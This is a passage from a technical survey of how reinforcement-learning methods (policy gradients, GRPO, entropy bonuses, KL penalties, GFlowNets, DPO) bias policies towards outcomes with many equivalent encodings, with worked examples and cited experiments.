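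A poor start can cause a much longer delay. In one of their tests, three actions earned 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% was close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best action. At the swapped start, the average reward J is about 0.15, so the push is 0.01 × 0.85, or 0.0085, on the best action and 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.038, on the second-best. The policy comes to choose the second-best action most of the time, which brings J close to 0.9. The best action then beats the average by only 0.1 and has a tiny probability, so its score hardly changes. Anyone who inferred preferences from the policy's probabilities during those thousands of steps would have got the ranking wrong.

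Garg and colleagues point out that this can also happen when the environment changes after training, or when the policy was trained on a different task. A probability near 1 may then reflect an earlier reward.

### Chance breaks ties when updates use samples

The exact gradient is rarely available, because computing it requires the reward of every action, including the ones the policy didn't take. Most methods instead update the policy using the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) derives how one such update changes the scores. The update uses the advantage D, which is the reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of J. If the policy takes action a, the score of a changes by η(1 − π(a))D and the score of every other action b changes by −ηπ(b)D.

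These changes average out to the exact gradient, but each one moves the chosen action's score in the opposite direction from the scores of equivalent actions. If the four good buttons each have a probability of 1/4 and D = 1, pressing a1 raises its score by 0.75η and lowers the other three by 0.25η each, even though two of those three also lead to A.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that this is why language models lose variety when they train on problems with checkable answers. They study GRPO, a common algorithm for such training. It samples K answers to a question, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and bases the advantages on how each reward compares with the group's average. All correct answers in a group therefore have the same positive advantage, D⁺. In a simplified model with one score per answer, the advantages in the group cancel out in a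 way that leaves a simple rule: each correct answer's score rises by ηD⁺ times the number of times it came up. The expected change in the gap between two correct answers y1 and y2 is then

ηKD⁺(π(y1) − π(y2))

The lead grows as it does under the exact gradient, except that an uneven sample is now enough to start it from a perfect tie. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, the policy rarely samples it, so it has little chance of recovering.

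They tested this on a policy with twenty outputs, three of them correct, and trained it for 300 steps per run. When the three correct outputs started equally likely, the policy collapsed onto one of them in all five runs: the first output three times and each of the others once. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, it collapsed onto the most likely one in all five runs. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so reward alone would not have revealed the collapse.

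The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody can list every correct answer. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty to GRPO for uneven probability among correct answers and trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On average, at least one of 64 sampled answers to a maths problem was correct 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points more often than with GRPO alone. Accuracy on a single attempt changed little for two of the models and fell by 2 points for the third. These results fit their explanation but don't show that the lost variety began with lucky draws.

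The proposed remedy also depends on how many encodings a strategy has. In the theory, each answer is a cluster of solutions that share a strategy, but the training procedure weights individual responses by how improbable they are. If it reached its target of equal probability for every correct response, a strategy with three wordings would have three times the probability of a strategy with one.

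Garg and colleagues' alternative update changes only the score of the action taken, by η times the advantage. On average, this gives the same gradient when the baseline is exactly J, but the scores are noisier when the policy is nearly certain, which helps it escape from a bad action. A baseline that is too high also pushes the policy towards variety. If the baseline is fixed at a value B₀ above every reward, the expected updates pull the policy towards probabilities proportional to 1/(B₀ − r(a)). With B₀ = 2, the five buttons would settle at 67% for A, 22% for B and 11% for c, so A would still be three times as likely as B.

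### An update that stops after a fixed amount

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) object to policies that become certain because of a small difference in reward. Their example is a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The baseline is the last reward the model received. Each time the model returns to "wedding" after "party", the reward exceeds the baseline by 0.5 and the score for "wedding" rises again. This can happen any number of times, so the same reward for the same word can raise the score indefinitely.

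They propose giving each action its own baseline, an estimate of that action's value. (They call this action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE.) The first "wedding" adds 1 to its score and the first "party" adds 0.5. The estimates are then correct and the updates stop. If the estimates start at zero and adjust fully after each reward, every action's final score is its starting score plus its reward. With π0 for the starting policy, this means that

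π(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(r(a))

If a policy starts out equally likely to choose pizza or cookies, rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies lead it to choose pizza 27% of the time and cookies 73% of the time, whereas a policy trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method would end up choosing cookies almost every time.

The new baseline also changes what happens to ties. Suppose the four good buttons start with equal scores and the baseline starts at 0. Under the post's version of the ordinary update, the first press adds 1 to the pressed button's score. The baseline is then 1, so later presses have no effect, and the button pressed first keeps a probability of 47.5%. With separate baselines, each button's score rises by 1 on its first press, and all four end at 25%.

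ACTDE therefore preserves the starting split between equally good actions, including any effect of the action list. The size of a reward difference can still be recovered, because training changes the log odds between two single encodings by exactly the difference in their rewards. Someone who knows the starting policy can subtract its log odds from the final ones, but they also need to know how fast the estimates adjust. If each estimate moves only halfway towards the reward at each update, the total added to the score doubles, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

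Commenters on the post disagreed with its diagnosis. One argued that the advantage itself is correct, that the oscillation comes from estimating the baseline with a fixed learning rate, and that the collapse comes from too little exploration. The authors replied that their method converges even with a fixed learning rate. With the exact gradient, J is correct at every step, and the score for "wedding" rises more and more slowly but without limit. This supports the commenter on the oscillation, but it also means that a better baseline wouldn't by itself keep the scores finite.

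Another objection is that we often want a policy to be nearly certain. If one action saves a life and the other is murder, the policy shouldn't keep a fixed chance of murder just because the gap between their rewards is finite. One author replied to a similar point that he sees reward as shaping how a system makes decisions, not as stating what is best. That view concerns what training should do and doesn't remove the risk in the example. Commenters also noted that entropy bonuses and penalties for moving away from a reference policy already prevent collapse, and that their theory is better understood.

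The authors' experiment gave mixed results. They trained a small transformer to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where the best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, settled on alternating almost at once. ACTDE kept a mixture of strategies, but the mixture varied between trials and was still drifting after 10,000 rounds of training. The authors suspected that the mixture was moving toward equal probabilities rather than a softmax over returns. If so, the final probabilities would contain no information about reward.

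### Shared weights

So far each button has had an independent score, but a neural network computes all its scores from shared weights. Li's formulas give the intended change in scores for an update. The actual change also depends on the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each score responds to each weight.

In the extreme case, A's three buttons share a single score. The gradient for that score is the sum of the three buttons' separate gradients, which is π(A)(r − J). A successful press of one button raises all three equally, so they no longer compete with one another. But from a uniform start, A has 60% because it has three buttons, while B has 20%, so A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's. By the time c has fallen to 1%, A has 90% and B has 9%, although they earn the same reward.

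In most networks, the actions' scores are somewhere between fully separate and fully shared. If each score is a weighted sum of an action's features, with the same weights for all actions, updating one action's score also changes another's to the extent that their features overlap.

Different situations also share weights, so learning in one can change the policy's probabilities in others. In *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022) trained a simple policy-gradient agent to label images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Naming a digit correctly raised that label's score for all images and lowered the scores of the other labels. For most of its training, the agent hardly ever answered 2, 7 or 8, even though those answers earned just as much when they were right. An agent that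 learned to predict the reward of each label didn't have this problem, and both agents solved the task in a similar time. The low probabilities of 2, 7 and 8 therefore came from how the agent learned, not from lower rewards.

### Choosing a category first

A designer who knows which buttons are equivalent can have the policy choose in two stages, first an outcome and then a button for it. The probability of a1 is then π(A) × π(a1 | A), with separate scores for each stage. Writing r(A) for the average reward of A's buttons under the current policy, the gradients are

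category A: π(A)(r(A) − J)
button a1: π(a1)(r(a1) − r(A))

If all of A's buttons earn the same, the second gradient is zero. An early lead for a1 then stays the same, whereas in a flat list it would grow. If the three categories start equal, A and B stay equal however many buttons each has. The table shows the results for each arrangement, calculated using small exact steps with A and B equally good.

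| Arrangement of scores | A, B and c at the start | A when c reaches 1% | B when c reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per button | 60%, 20%, 20% | 74% | 25% |
| One per button | 40%, 40%, 20% | 25% | 74% |
| A's buttons share one | 60%, 20%, 20% | 90% | 9% |
| A's buttons share one | 40%, 40%, 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Category first, then button | 33%, 33%, 33% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

With sampled updates, a two-stage policy can still drift towards A or B by chance. If the second stage uses J as its baseline, the policy can also drift towards one of A's buttons, because each successful press makes the sampled button more likely. Using r(A) as the second stage's baseline prevents this drift among A's buttons when they all always earn the same reward.

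As with nests, the result depends on how someone groups the options. If a designer mistakenly gives A two categories, A starts with twice B's share. Language models also choose in stages, but those stages follow the wording of an answer, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are on different branches from the first token.

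## Entropy bonuses favour outcomes with many encodings

A policy trained on reward alone can settle on one action early and then rarely try the others. Designers often guard against this with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how random a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy of a policy, H(π), is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K actions are equally likely. With an entropy bonus, training maximises J + τH(π), the expected reward plus τ times the entropy. Baram and colleagues say the bonus encourages exploration and keeps training stable.

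For a single choice, the policy that maximises this sum is a softmax over rewards at temperature τ. Moving a little probability from action a to action b changes the sum in proportion to

[r(b) − τ log π(b)] − [r(a) − τ log π(a)]

At the maximum no such move can help, so r(a) − τ log π(a) must be the same for every action, and π(a) is therefore proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). A designer who adds the bonus only to keep the policy exploring also gets a policy that counts every encoding as a separate option.

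Only one policy maximises the sum, so the starting point no longer matters if training reaches that policy. In the earlier example with five buttons, training on reward alone brought A to 74% from one start and to 25% from another. With an entropy bonus and τ = 0.1, the best policy gives A 75%, B 25% and c about 0.001%. The split between A and B now depends only on how many buttons each has.

### An advantage worth τ log n

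To work out the size of this effect, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, divide the entropy into two parts. With π(m) for the class probability of outcome m,

H(π) = H(outcomes) + Σ π(m) H(encodings of m)

The first part is the entropy of the class probabilities. The second is the average entropy of the choice among encodings, given the outcome. The policy that picks uniformly among A's three buttons and b has a total entropy of log 4, or 1.386. Uncertainty about whether A or B will happen contributes 0.562, and uncertainty about which of A's buttons the policy will press contributes 0.824.

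If all the encodings of an outcome earn the same reward, the policy can spread its probability evenly over them at no cost. Doing so raises the entropy within outcome m to its maximum, log n(m). What remains is a choice among outcomes, in which the policy maximises

Σ π(m) [r(m) + τ log n(m)] + τH(outcomes)

An outcome with n encodings therefore has an advantage equivalent to τ log n of extra reward, as it does under softmax choice. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's and τ = 1, the best policy again picks B 47.5% of the time. Adding a fourth button for A would lower this to 40%.

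In practice the weight on the bonus is often small. At τ = 0.02, having three buttons for the same outcome is worth only 0.022 units of reward. But the number of encodings grows quickly when an action has many parts. If an action can include or omit any of ten details that make no difference, each outcome has 1,024 encodings, which are worth 0.14 at the same weight. An outcome that allows twice as many such details gets twice the advantage.

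The derivation assumes that the policy can produce any set of probabilities. A neural network with shared weights may not be able to, and training may stop before reaching the maximum, so a real policy's probabilities can differ from the derived ones.

### Rewarding variety in next states

Baram and colleagues argue that randomness over actions is only a stand-in for what designers want from the bonus, which is an agent that visits many different states. They propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. In this version, taking action a in state s earns

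g(s, a) = −E[log P(s′ | s, π)]

where s′ is the next state and P(s′ | s, π) is the probability that the policy as a whole moves there. An action earns more if it leads somewhere the policy seldom goes next.

This bonus is the sum of two terms. The first, which Baram and colleagues call model entropy, is the randomness that remains in the next state after the agent has chosen its action. A button that moved the agent to a random square would score highly on it. Rewarding this randomness may be useful for exploration, but it suits an agent poorly when the agent should control where it goes, and the term is also hard to estimate. They therefore concentrate on the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much the results of the chosen action differ from the policy's average results. They call this term "action redundancy", although it is lower for more redundant actions.

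If every action has one definite result, the first term is zero and the second becomes

−log(π(a) + probability of all other actions with the same result)

The quantity in brackets is the class probability. When the policy is uniform over the four buttons, the ordinary bonus for pressing any button is −log(1/4), or 1.39. The new bonus is still 1.39 for b but only −log(3/4), or 0.29, for each of A's buttons. The policy can therefore gain by shifting probability towards b until each outcome has probability 1/2.

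The table shows how the best policies differ when B is better by 1 and τ = 1.

| Buttons for A | Probability of B with a bonus on action entropy | Probability of B with a bonus on next-state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 73% |
| 35 | 7% | 73% |

The results in the right-hand column are encoding-invariant. But the new bonus does not determine how probability is split among A's buttons, and this changes how to recover a difference in reward from the trained policy. With the ordinary bonus, we can compare the probability of b with that of any one of A's buttons. With the new bonus, that comparison could give almost any answer, so we have to compare the class probabilities instead.

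To use the new bonus, an agent has to know which actions are equivalent. Baram and colleagues train a backward model, which takes two successive states and estimates which action the agent took between them. If the agent has moved to the square on its right, the model divides its probability among all the buttons that could have caused the move. They train it on the agent's own record of play. Another option is a forward model, which predicts the next state from the action, but states can be complicated (a whole screen of pixels, for instance), and someone would have to decide when two predicted states are close enough to count as the same.

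Dividing the backward model's probability for action a by the policy's and taking the logarithm gives the bonus directly. After the uniform policy presses a1, a perfect backward model gives a1 a probability of 1/3, because any of A's three buttons could have produced the result. The policy gave it 1/4, so the bonus is log(4/3), or 0.29, as before. The same calculation works when actions have random results.

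Whether this method treats two actions as the same depends on how the state is described. If one of A's buttons also switched on a lamp in a corner of the screen, the backward model could distinguish that button from the other two, and the agent would receive a bonus for pressing it.

### The four-room test and its successors

To test the method, Baram and colleagues built a four-room maze where the agent starts in the bottom right corner and the goal is in the top left. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and each attempt lasts at most 100 steps. It has one action each for up, down and left, but n copies of "Right".

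Until the agent first finds the goal, its only reward is the entropy bonus. A bonus on action entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. With n = 35 copies of "Right", this uniform policy goes right 92% of the time and left less than 3% of the time. In the starting corner, 36 of the 38 actions lead into a wall. The uniform policy has an action entropy of 3.64, compared with 2.28 for a policy that picks the four directions equally often and uses the copies of "Right" evenly. Entropy measured over directions is instead lower for the uniform policy, at 0.36 compared with 1.39.

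Baram and colleagues' experiment supported this. It compared Soft Actor-Critic, which uses the ordinary bonus, with a version that uses the new one. As n increased, the ordinary agent stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting point, while the modified agent still reached the goal. At n = 35, the modified agent's choices among the 38 actions were far from uniform.

An environment with 35 copies of one button is an extreme case, so the paper also reports tests on standard benchmarks. In several Atari games, every sequence of two moves became a single action, which expanded 4 actions to 16 in *Breakout* and 6 to 36 in three others. Many of these sequences have the same effect. An ordinary Q-learning agent generally gained nothing from the longer list. A version that recorded each result for all the equivalent actions at once did as well or considerably better. This supports the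 idea that redundancy slows learning, but these agents explored by taking occasional random actions, so the experiment didn't test entropy bonuses.

The tests with simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, do involve the bonus. Correcting for redundancy made little difference when the robot earned reward at every moment for its progress, but improved performance significantly when the robot earned nothing until it had travelled a minimum distance. This fits the formula, because a bonus of τ log n can decide what the agent does when there is no reward to outweigh it, but has much less influence when rewards are frequent and large.

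### Merging repairs that do the same thing

Two actions that lead to different next states can also be equivalent, if they differ only in details that don't matter for the task. In an example from biology, Gong and colleagues trained a policy to repair genome-scale metabolic models. Such a model is a network of the chemical reactions that an organism can carry out, and biologists use it to predict which nutrients the organism can grow on. These models often contain reactions that don't belong or lack ones that do. The policy adds and removes reactions chosen from a list of 28,301, and a simulation then checks whether the repaired model predicts the growth observed in the laboratory.

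A repair often includes edits that don't affect the check, so the same working repair can appear in a vast number of forms. To merge these, their program tries removing one edit at a time in a fixed order. If the removal doesn't change which predictions are right, it discards the edit and starts again. It stops when removing any single edit would change a result, and the remaining edits are the repair's core. Repairs with the same core count as the same hypothesis.

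They then ask which measures of variety are suitable for exploration. A suitable measure shouldn't change when probability moves between forms of a repair that share a core. They prove that a measure has this property if and only if it depends on the core probabilities alone. Two policies with the same core probabilities can differ only in how they divide probability within cores, so a measure that ignores those divisions must give both policies the same value. This rules out the ordinary entropy bonus but doesn't single out a replacement, since any function of the core probabilities qualifies.

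Calculating the entropy of the core probabilities would require adding up the probabilities of every edit set that leads to each core, so the training method, QuotientPO, works from samples. It draws 32 repairs for an organism, reduces them to cores and compares the cores in pairs. Counting exact matches would provide little information. If there were 10,000 equally likely cores, the 496 pairs in a sample would contain about 0.05 matches on average, so in nearly every sample, all the repairs would look equally novel.

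QuotientPO therefore gives partial credit for overlap. If J is the number of edits that two cores share, divided by the number that appear in either of them, the similarity of the cores is

k = exp(−(1 − J)/h)

with h = 0.25 in the main experiment. Identical cores have a similarity of 1, cores with J = 1/2 have 0.14, and cores with nothing in common have 0.02. During training, a repair loses credit if its core resembles the others in the sample more than average, and gains credit if it resembles them less. This makes the measure depend on encoding again in one respect. Extra edits that do nothing no longer matter, but if biologists listed one reaction as two successive steps, the overlaps would change. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that overlap in edits is a measure of structure and not of biological equivalence.

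The experiment compared training methods on 2,212 metabolic models that the policy had not seen. Success@32 is the percentage of models for which at least one of 32 sampled repairs reproduced all the observations. The last column is the average number of different cores among the successful repairs.

| Method | Success@32 (± standard deviation over three runs) | Successful cores per model |
|---|---|---|
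| GRPO alone | 17.93% ± 1.54 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with an action-entropy bonus | 17.12% ± 1.41 | 0.48 |
| QuotientPO | 20.10% ± 0.52 | 0.57 |

The action-entropy bonus did not help. The policy trained with it produced many different edit sets, but over 80% of them were duplicates once reduced to cores. QuotientPO did better, though three runs per method are too few to be confident in a difference of 2.2 points. A rough calculation from the spread gives p ≈ 0.12 for its lead over GRPO alone.

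Other comparisons support the result. When Gong and colleagues applied the same similarity formula to the original edit sets instead of the cores, Success@32 fell to 18.16%, which suggests that most of the gain comes from merging. The three methods also ranked in the same order under a different training algorithm, with 15.75% for the plain version, 14.29% with an action-entropy bonus and 17.21% with QuotientPO. The gain in variety is harder to establish, because a method that succeeds more often will also tend to find more cores. When they compared sets of eight successful repairs, the lead shrank to 2.78 different cores against 2.66.

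Merging actions in this way depends on the check that decides whether two repairs count as the same. If an edit affects growth only on a nutrient that no laboratory tried, it doesn't change the result of the check, so the program discards it as redundant. The grouping also depends on the order in which the program tests edits for removal. If adding either of two reactions would restore growth, a repair that adds both loses whichever the program tests first, so the program groups it with repairs that add only the other. The check must therefore be trustworthy and use little enough compute to run many times for every sample.

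### Routes of several steps

When a task takes several steps, an outcome can have many encodings even if no button has a duplicate, because different routes can lead to it. The agent usually receives the entropy bonus at every step. If actions have deterministic results and there is no discounting, the expected entropies of the steps add up to the entropy of the whole route, so the task is equivalent to a single choice among routes. The best policy then gives each route a probability proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the total reward along it. An outcome with N equally good routes is therefore as likely as an outcome with one route whose total reward is τ log N higher.

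N can be very large. If a corridor takes ten steps and each step has two equivalent buttons, there are 1,024 ways to walk down it, which together are worth an entropy bonus of 6.9τ. Routes can also multiply without redundant buttons. Suppose an agent on a grid takes four steps, each either right or up. Only one route ends four squares to the right, while six end two squares to the right and two up. If all the end squares earn the same reward, the best policy ends two right and two up six times as often as four to the right.

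Extra options at later steps also affect the value of earlier actions. Always taking the policy's most likely action works for a single choice, because b is more likely than any one of A's buttons whenever B is better, but it can fail over several steps. Suppose the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door leads to a room with three buttons, each of which earns 0.5. With the entropy bonus at τ = 1, the room is worth 0.5 + log 3, or 1.60. The best policy therefore takes the right door 65% of the time, and someone who followed its most likely action would earn 0.5 instead of 1. Each door has only one button, so someone looking only at the first step could not tell why the policy favours the right door.

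Applying softmax at each step to ordinary action values, which don't include later bonuses, gives a different policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares the two approaches in a study of how to infer people's goals from the routes they take. In its example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the first two share a stretch of road before they divide. A traveller who chooses step by step takes each of the two roads at the start with probability 1/2. The shared road then divides, and the traveller again takes each branch with probability 1/2, so the first two routes have probability 1/4 each and the third has 1/2. A model that weights whole routes gives each of them 1/3.

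The step-by-step probabilities depend on where the roads fork, so they are different on the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same. If the three routes leave B by separate roads, for example, each gets 1/3. Probability is divided at each junction only among the roads that leave it, so a route with few junctions keeps more of its probability. Researchers who work on labelling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, call this problem label bias. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best route may not be the most likely one. If the third route from A to B is worse than the others by 0.5 and τ = 1, it still has a probability of 38%, against 31% for each of the better two.

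They tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After learning drivers' preferences for different kinds of road and turn, each model predicted the routes of 7,403 further trips. The whole-route model's most likely route covered an average of 78.8% of the distance that the driver actually took, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4%. These differences are small but statistically significant. The gap in probabilities was larger, with the whole-route model making the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as likely as the step-by-step model did, on (geometric) average. But the comparison covers all the routes in a city and doesn't isolate cases where some are nearly the same.

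In those cases, a probability of 1/3 for each route can be the less reasonable answer. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) consider a similar network and shrink the part where the first two routes differ. When that part has almost vanished, a traveller would hardly regard the first two as separate routes, so we would expect probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. This is the two-bus problem again, which they attribute to independence of irrelevant alternatives.

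They solve this by giving each junction s its own weight μ(s) on randomness. If a junction leads to two equally good roads, having the choice adds μ(s) log 2 to the junction's value. Setting μ(s) = 1 at every junction gives the whole-route model. As μ at the second fork goes to zero, so does the value added by the extra road, and the combined probability of the first two routes approaches one half. The weight works like λ in a nested logit model, with junctions in place of nests. The table shows what each model predicts at τ = 1.

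| Model | Equal routes: first two (each), third | Third worse by 0.5: first two (each), third |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 25%, 50% | 31%, 38% |
| Whole routes | 33%, 33% | 38%, 23% |
| μ = 0.5 at the second fork | 29%, 41% | 35%, 30% |

Mai and colleagues learn both the weights and the rewards from data, using features that describe how much the routes through a junction overlap. They report that this method recovered rewards and routes better than the standard models did, on taxi data and in an artificial grid.

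Baram and colleagues propose rewarding next-state entropy, which counts buttons that lead to the same next square as one. It would still count the three roads to B separately, because they pass through different places.

### Sampling objects instead of routes

Counting routes is a particular problem when a policy builds an object piece by piece, because the same object can usually be assembled in many orders. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a policy trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to its reward R(x), however many ways there are to build it. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) notes that researchers introduced GFlowNets as an alternative to entropy-based methods that favour objects with many construction sequences.

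To achieve this, a GFlowNet uses a second policy that runs backwards, taking a finished object apart one step at a time. The backward policy gives every route to an object a share of that object's reward, and the shares add up to 1. Training aims for a balance on every route:

Z × P(route) = R(x) × (backward probability of the route, starting from x)

Here Z is a constant that the network learns. Adding both sides over all routes to x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), so P(x) does not depend on the number of routes. On the grid with four steps, the six routes to the middle square share one unit of reward, while the single route to the far right square has a whole unit. Each of the five end squares then has a probability of 1/5.

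The cancellation fails if the network treats equivalent actions as different. In many applications the object is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (Ma, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a graph with three interchangeable nodes. Attaching a new node to any of them produces the same graph, but there is only one way to undo the step. If training treats the three actions as leading to different graphs, the forward flow is wrong by a factor of three.

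Kim and colleagues show that when the policy builds graphs node by node or edge by edge, it samples them in proportion to R(x) divided by the number of symmetries, the ways of swapping nodes that leave the graph unchanged. In effect, each distinct way of numbering a graph's nodes counts as a separate object, and a symmetric graph has fewer of these numberings.

The smallest case has the same numbers as the buttons for A and B. The policy starts with three separate nodes, adds edges, and may stop once all three are connected. The result is either a line or a triangle. The line has two symmetries and can be drawn on numbered nodes in three ways, depending on which node is in the middle. The triangle has six symmetries and can be drawn in only one way. If both earn a reward of 1, solving the balance equations without a correction gives the line a probability of 3/4 and the triangle 1/4, with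 Z = 4 when it should be 2.

Kim and colleagues ran this experiment with six nodes, which can form 112 different connected graphs. Without a correction, the network learned a Z of 26,706, close to the 26,704 ways of drawing those graphs on numbered nodes. With a correction, it learned a Z of 112 and sampled all the graphs equally often.

The correction multiplies the reward of each finished graph by its number of symmetries, which cancels the bias. Ma and colleagues had earlier looked for equivalent actions at every step by comparing numerical fingerprints of the graphs. Comparing one type of fingerprint produced only 38 mistakes in about 2.5 million cases, but doing this at every step takes time. Kim and colleagues prove that a single adjustment at the end is enough. In a test with 72,296 possible graphs, the single adjustment was about as accurate as an exact check at every step under one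 training objective, but it took longer to converge under another.

The bias takes a different form when a policy assembles molecules from ready-made fragments. A ring of six identical carbon atoms has six equivalent places to attach the next fragment, so six different actions produce the same molecule. The policy therefore uses symmetric fragments too often. In 5,000 molecules, an uncorrected network used the six-carbon ring cyclohexane 5,220 times, while a corrected one used it 1,042 times. Someone who saw only the uncorrected network's output might conclude that these rings earned high rewards.

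Correcting the bias doesn't always produce better molecules. In the fragment task, the average reward of the best molecules rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.952. When the policy built molecules atom by atom, the average changed from 1.090 to 1.091, well within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that symmetric molecules tended to have lower rewards in that task, so the bias may have done little harm.

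A GFlowNet also treats objects as different unless someone has specified that they are the same. Gong and colleagues trained one to sample edit sets in proportion to reward, without merging those that shared a core. As with the action-entropy bonus, more than 80% of the distinct repairs it produced were duplicates. Its Success@32 was only 13.1%, but it also did much worse than GRPO when allowed a single attempt (3.2% against 7.4%), so duplication can't fully explain its poor performance.

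## Penalties towards a reference policy

An entropy bonus pulls a policy towards choosing evenly among all its actions. This wouldn't suit a language model, because nearly every possible string of tokens is gibberish. When developers train a language model on feedback, they usually penalise it instead for moving away from a reference policy π0, which is the model as it was when this stage of training began. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

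KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Training maximises J − τKL(π‖π0). A single action a can be a whole reply to a prompt.

By the same argument as for the entropy bonus, r(a) − τ log(π(a)/π0(a)) must be the same for every action at the maximum. Therefore

π(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(b) exp(r(b)/τ) over all actions b. If π0 is uniform, it cancels out and leaves a softmax over rewards, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty towards a uniform policy. In general, as Pitis points out, the log odds of two actions are their difference in reward divided by τ, plus log(π0(a)/π0(b)). The second term works like the fixed bias in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model.

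### What the reference contributes

Suppose that all encodings of A earn r_A and all encodings of B earn r_B. Adding up the probabilities in each class gives

π(A)/π(B) = [π0(A)/π0(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B)/τ)

The number of encodings no longer appears, so it matters only if it affected π0. The table shows this for A's three buttons and B's one at τ = 1, with two reference policies.

| Reference policy | A to B after training, equal rewards | Probability of B, if B is better by 1 | π(b)/π(a1), if B is better by 1 |
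|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the four buttons | 3 to 1 | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Uniform over the two outcomes | 1 to 1 | 73% | 8.2 |

When the rewards are equal, training leaves the reference policy's split unchanged, so the penalised policy is encoding-invariant only if the reference policy is. Comparing single buttons gave the right answer for softmax over action values, but the last column shows that it can mislead here. With the second reference policy, b is 8.2 times as likely as a1 after training, but it was already three times as likely before.

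Dividing by the reference probability removes this head start. Rearranging the formula for π(a) gives

τ log(π(a)/π0(a)) = r(a) − τ log Z

With B better by 1, this log ratio is −0.36 for each of A's buttons and 0.64 for b under the first reference policy, and −0.62 and 0.38 under the second. The difference is 1 both times, which is the difference in reward. We get the same result whether we compare single buttons or class probabilities. (Domain-conditional PMI, a score for comparing possible answers to a question, is a similar ratio.)

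The raw probability also reflects whatever else the reference policy had learned, such as how common a word is or how people tend to write. Suppose a model proposes a popular baby name twenty times as often as a rare one, both before and after training. The popular name is still more probable, but the two log ratios are equal, so the rewards for the two names were the same.

Even when training works perfectly, the log ratio can't compare replies to different prompts, because Z depends on the prompt. If every reply to one prompt has a reward of 5 and every reply to another has a reward of 1, the policy doesn't change on either prompt and all the log ratios are zero. The log ratio also leaves out any preference the reference policy already had. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually fine-tune a model on example replies before they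 train it on comparisons, and that these examples are sometimes the preferred replies from the same data. Some of the preference is then already in π0, along with multiplicity and word frequency, and the ratio removes all of them together.

### Rewards that differ between wordings

If the encodings of A earn different rewards, A's class probability is the same as if every encoding earned

r_A = τ log(average of exp(r(a)/τ))

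where the average is over A's encodings, weighted by their probabilities under π0. This effective reward is between the average reward and the best one, and τ determines where. In the earlier case where A's buttons were worth 0, −1 and −2, a uniform reference policy gives an effective reward of −0.97 at τ = 10, −0.69 at τ = 1 and −0.11 at τ = 0.1. As before, only the best one matters when τ is small.

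A high-reward wording adds less to an answer's effective reward if the reference policy rarely uses it. Suppose one wording in a thousand has a reward of 10 and the rest have a reward of 0. At τ = 1, the answer's effective reward is 3.1.

Errors in the reward can also reintroduce an advantage for outcomes with many encodings. Suppose a reward model, a network that scores replies, overrates half of A's wordings by 1 and underrates the other half by 1. The errors average to zero, but at τ = 1 they raise A's effective reward by 0.43, because the policy shifts towards the overrated wordings. If B has only one wording, its single error is as likely to lower its reward as to raise it. A can therefore gain from having many wordings even if π0 gives A and B equal probability.

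### Reading rewards from a trained model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the log ratio to train a policy without a separate reward model. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, set out the derivation. The usual method collects pairs of replies in which someone has preferred one reply, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. It then fits rewards so that the probability of the recorded choice, σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), is high, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). DPO replaces each reward with τ log(π(y)/π0(y)) + τ log Z. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the terms with Z cancel, and what remains is a loss for the policy itself:

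−log σ(τ log[π(y⁺)/π0(y⁺)] − τ log[π(y⁻)/π0(y⁻)])

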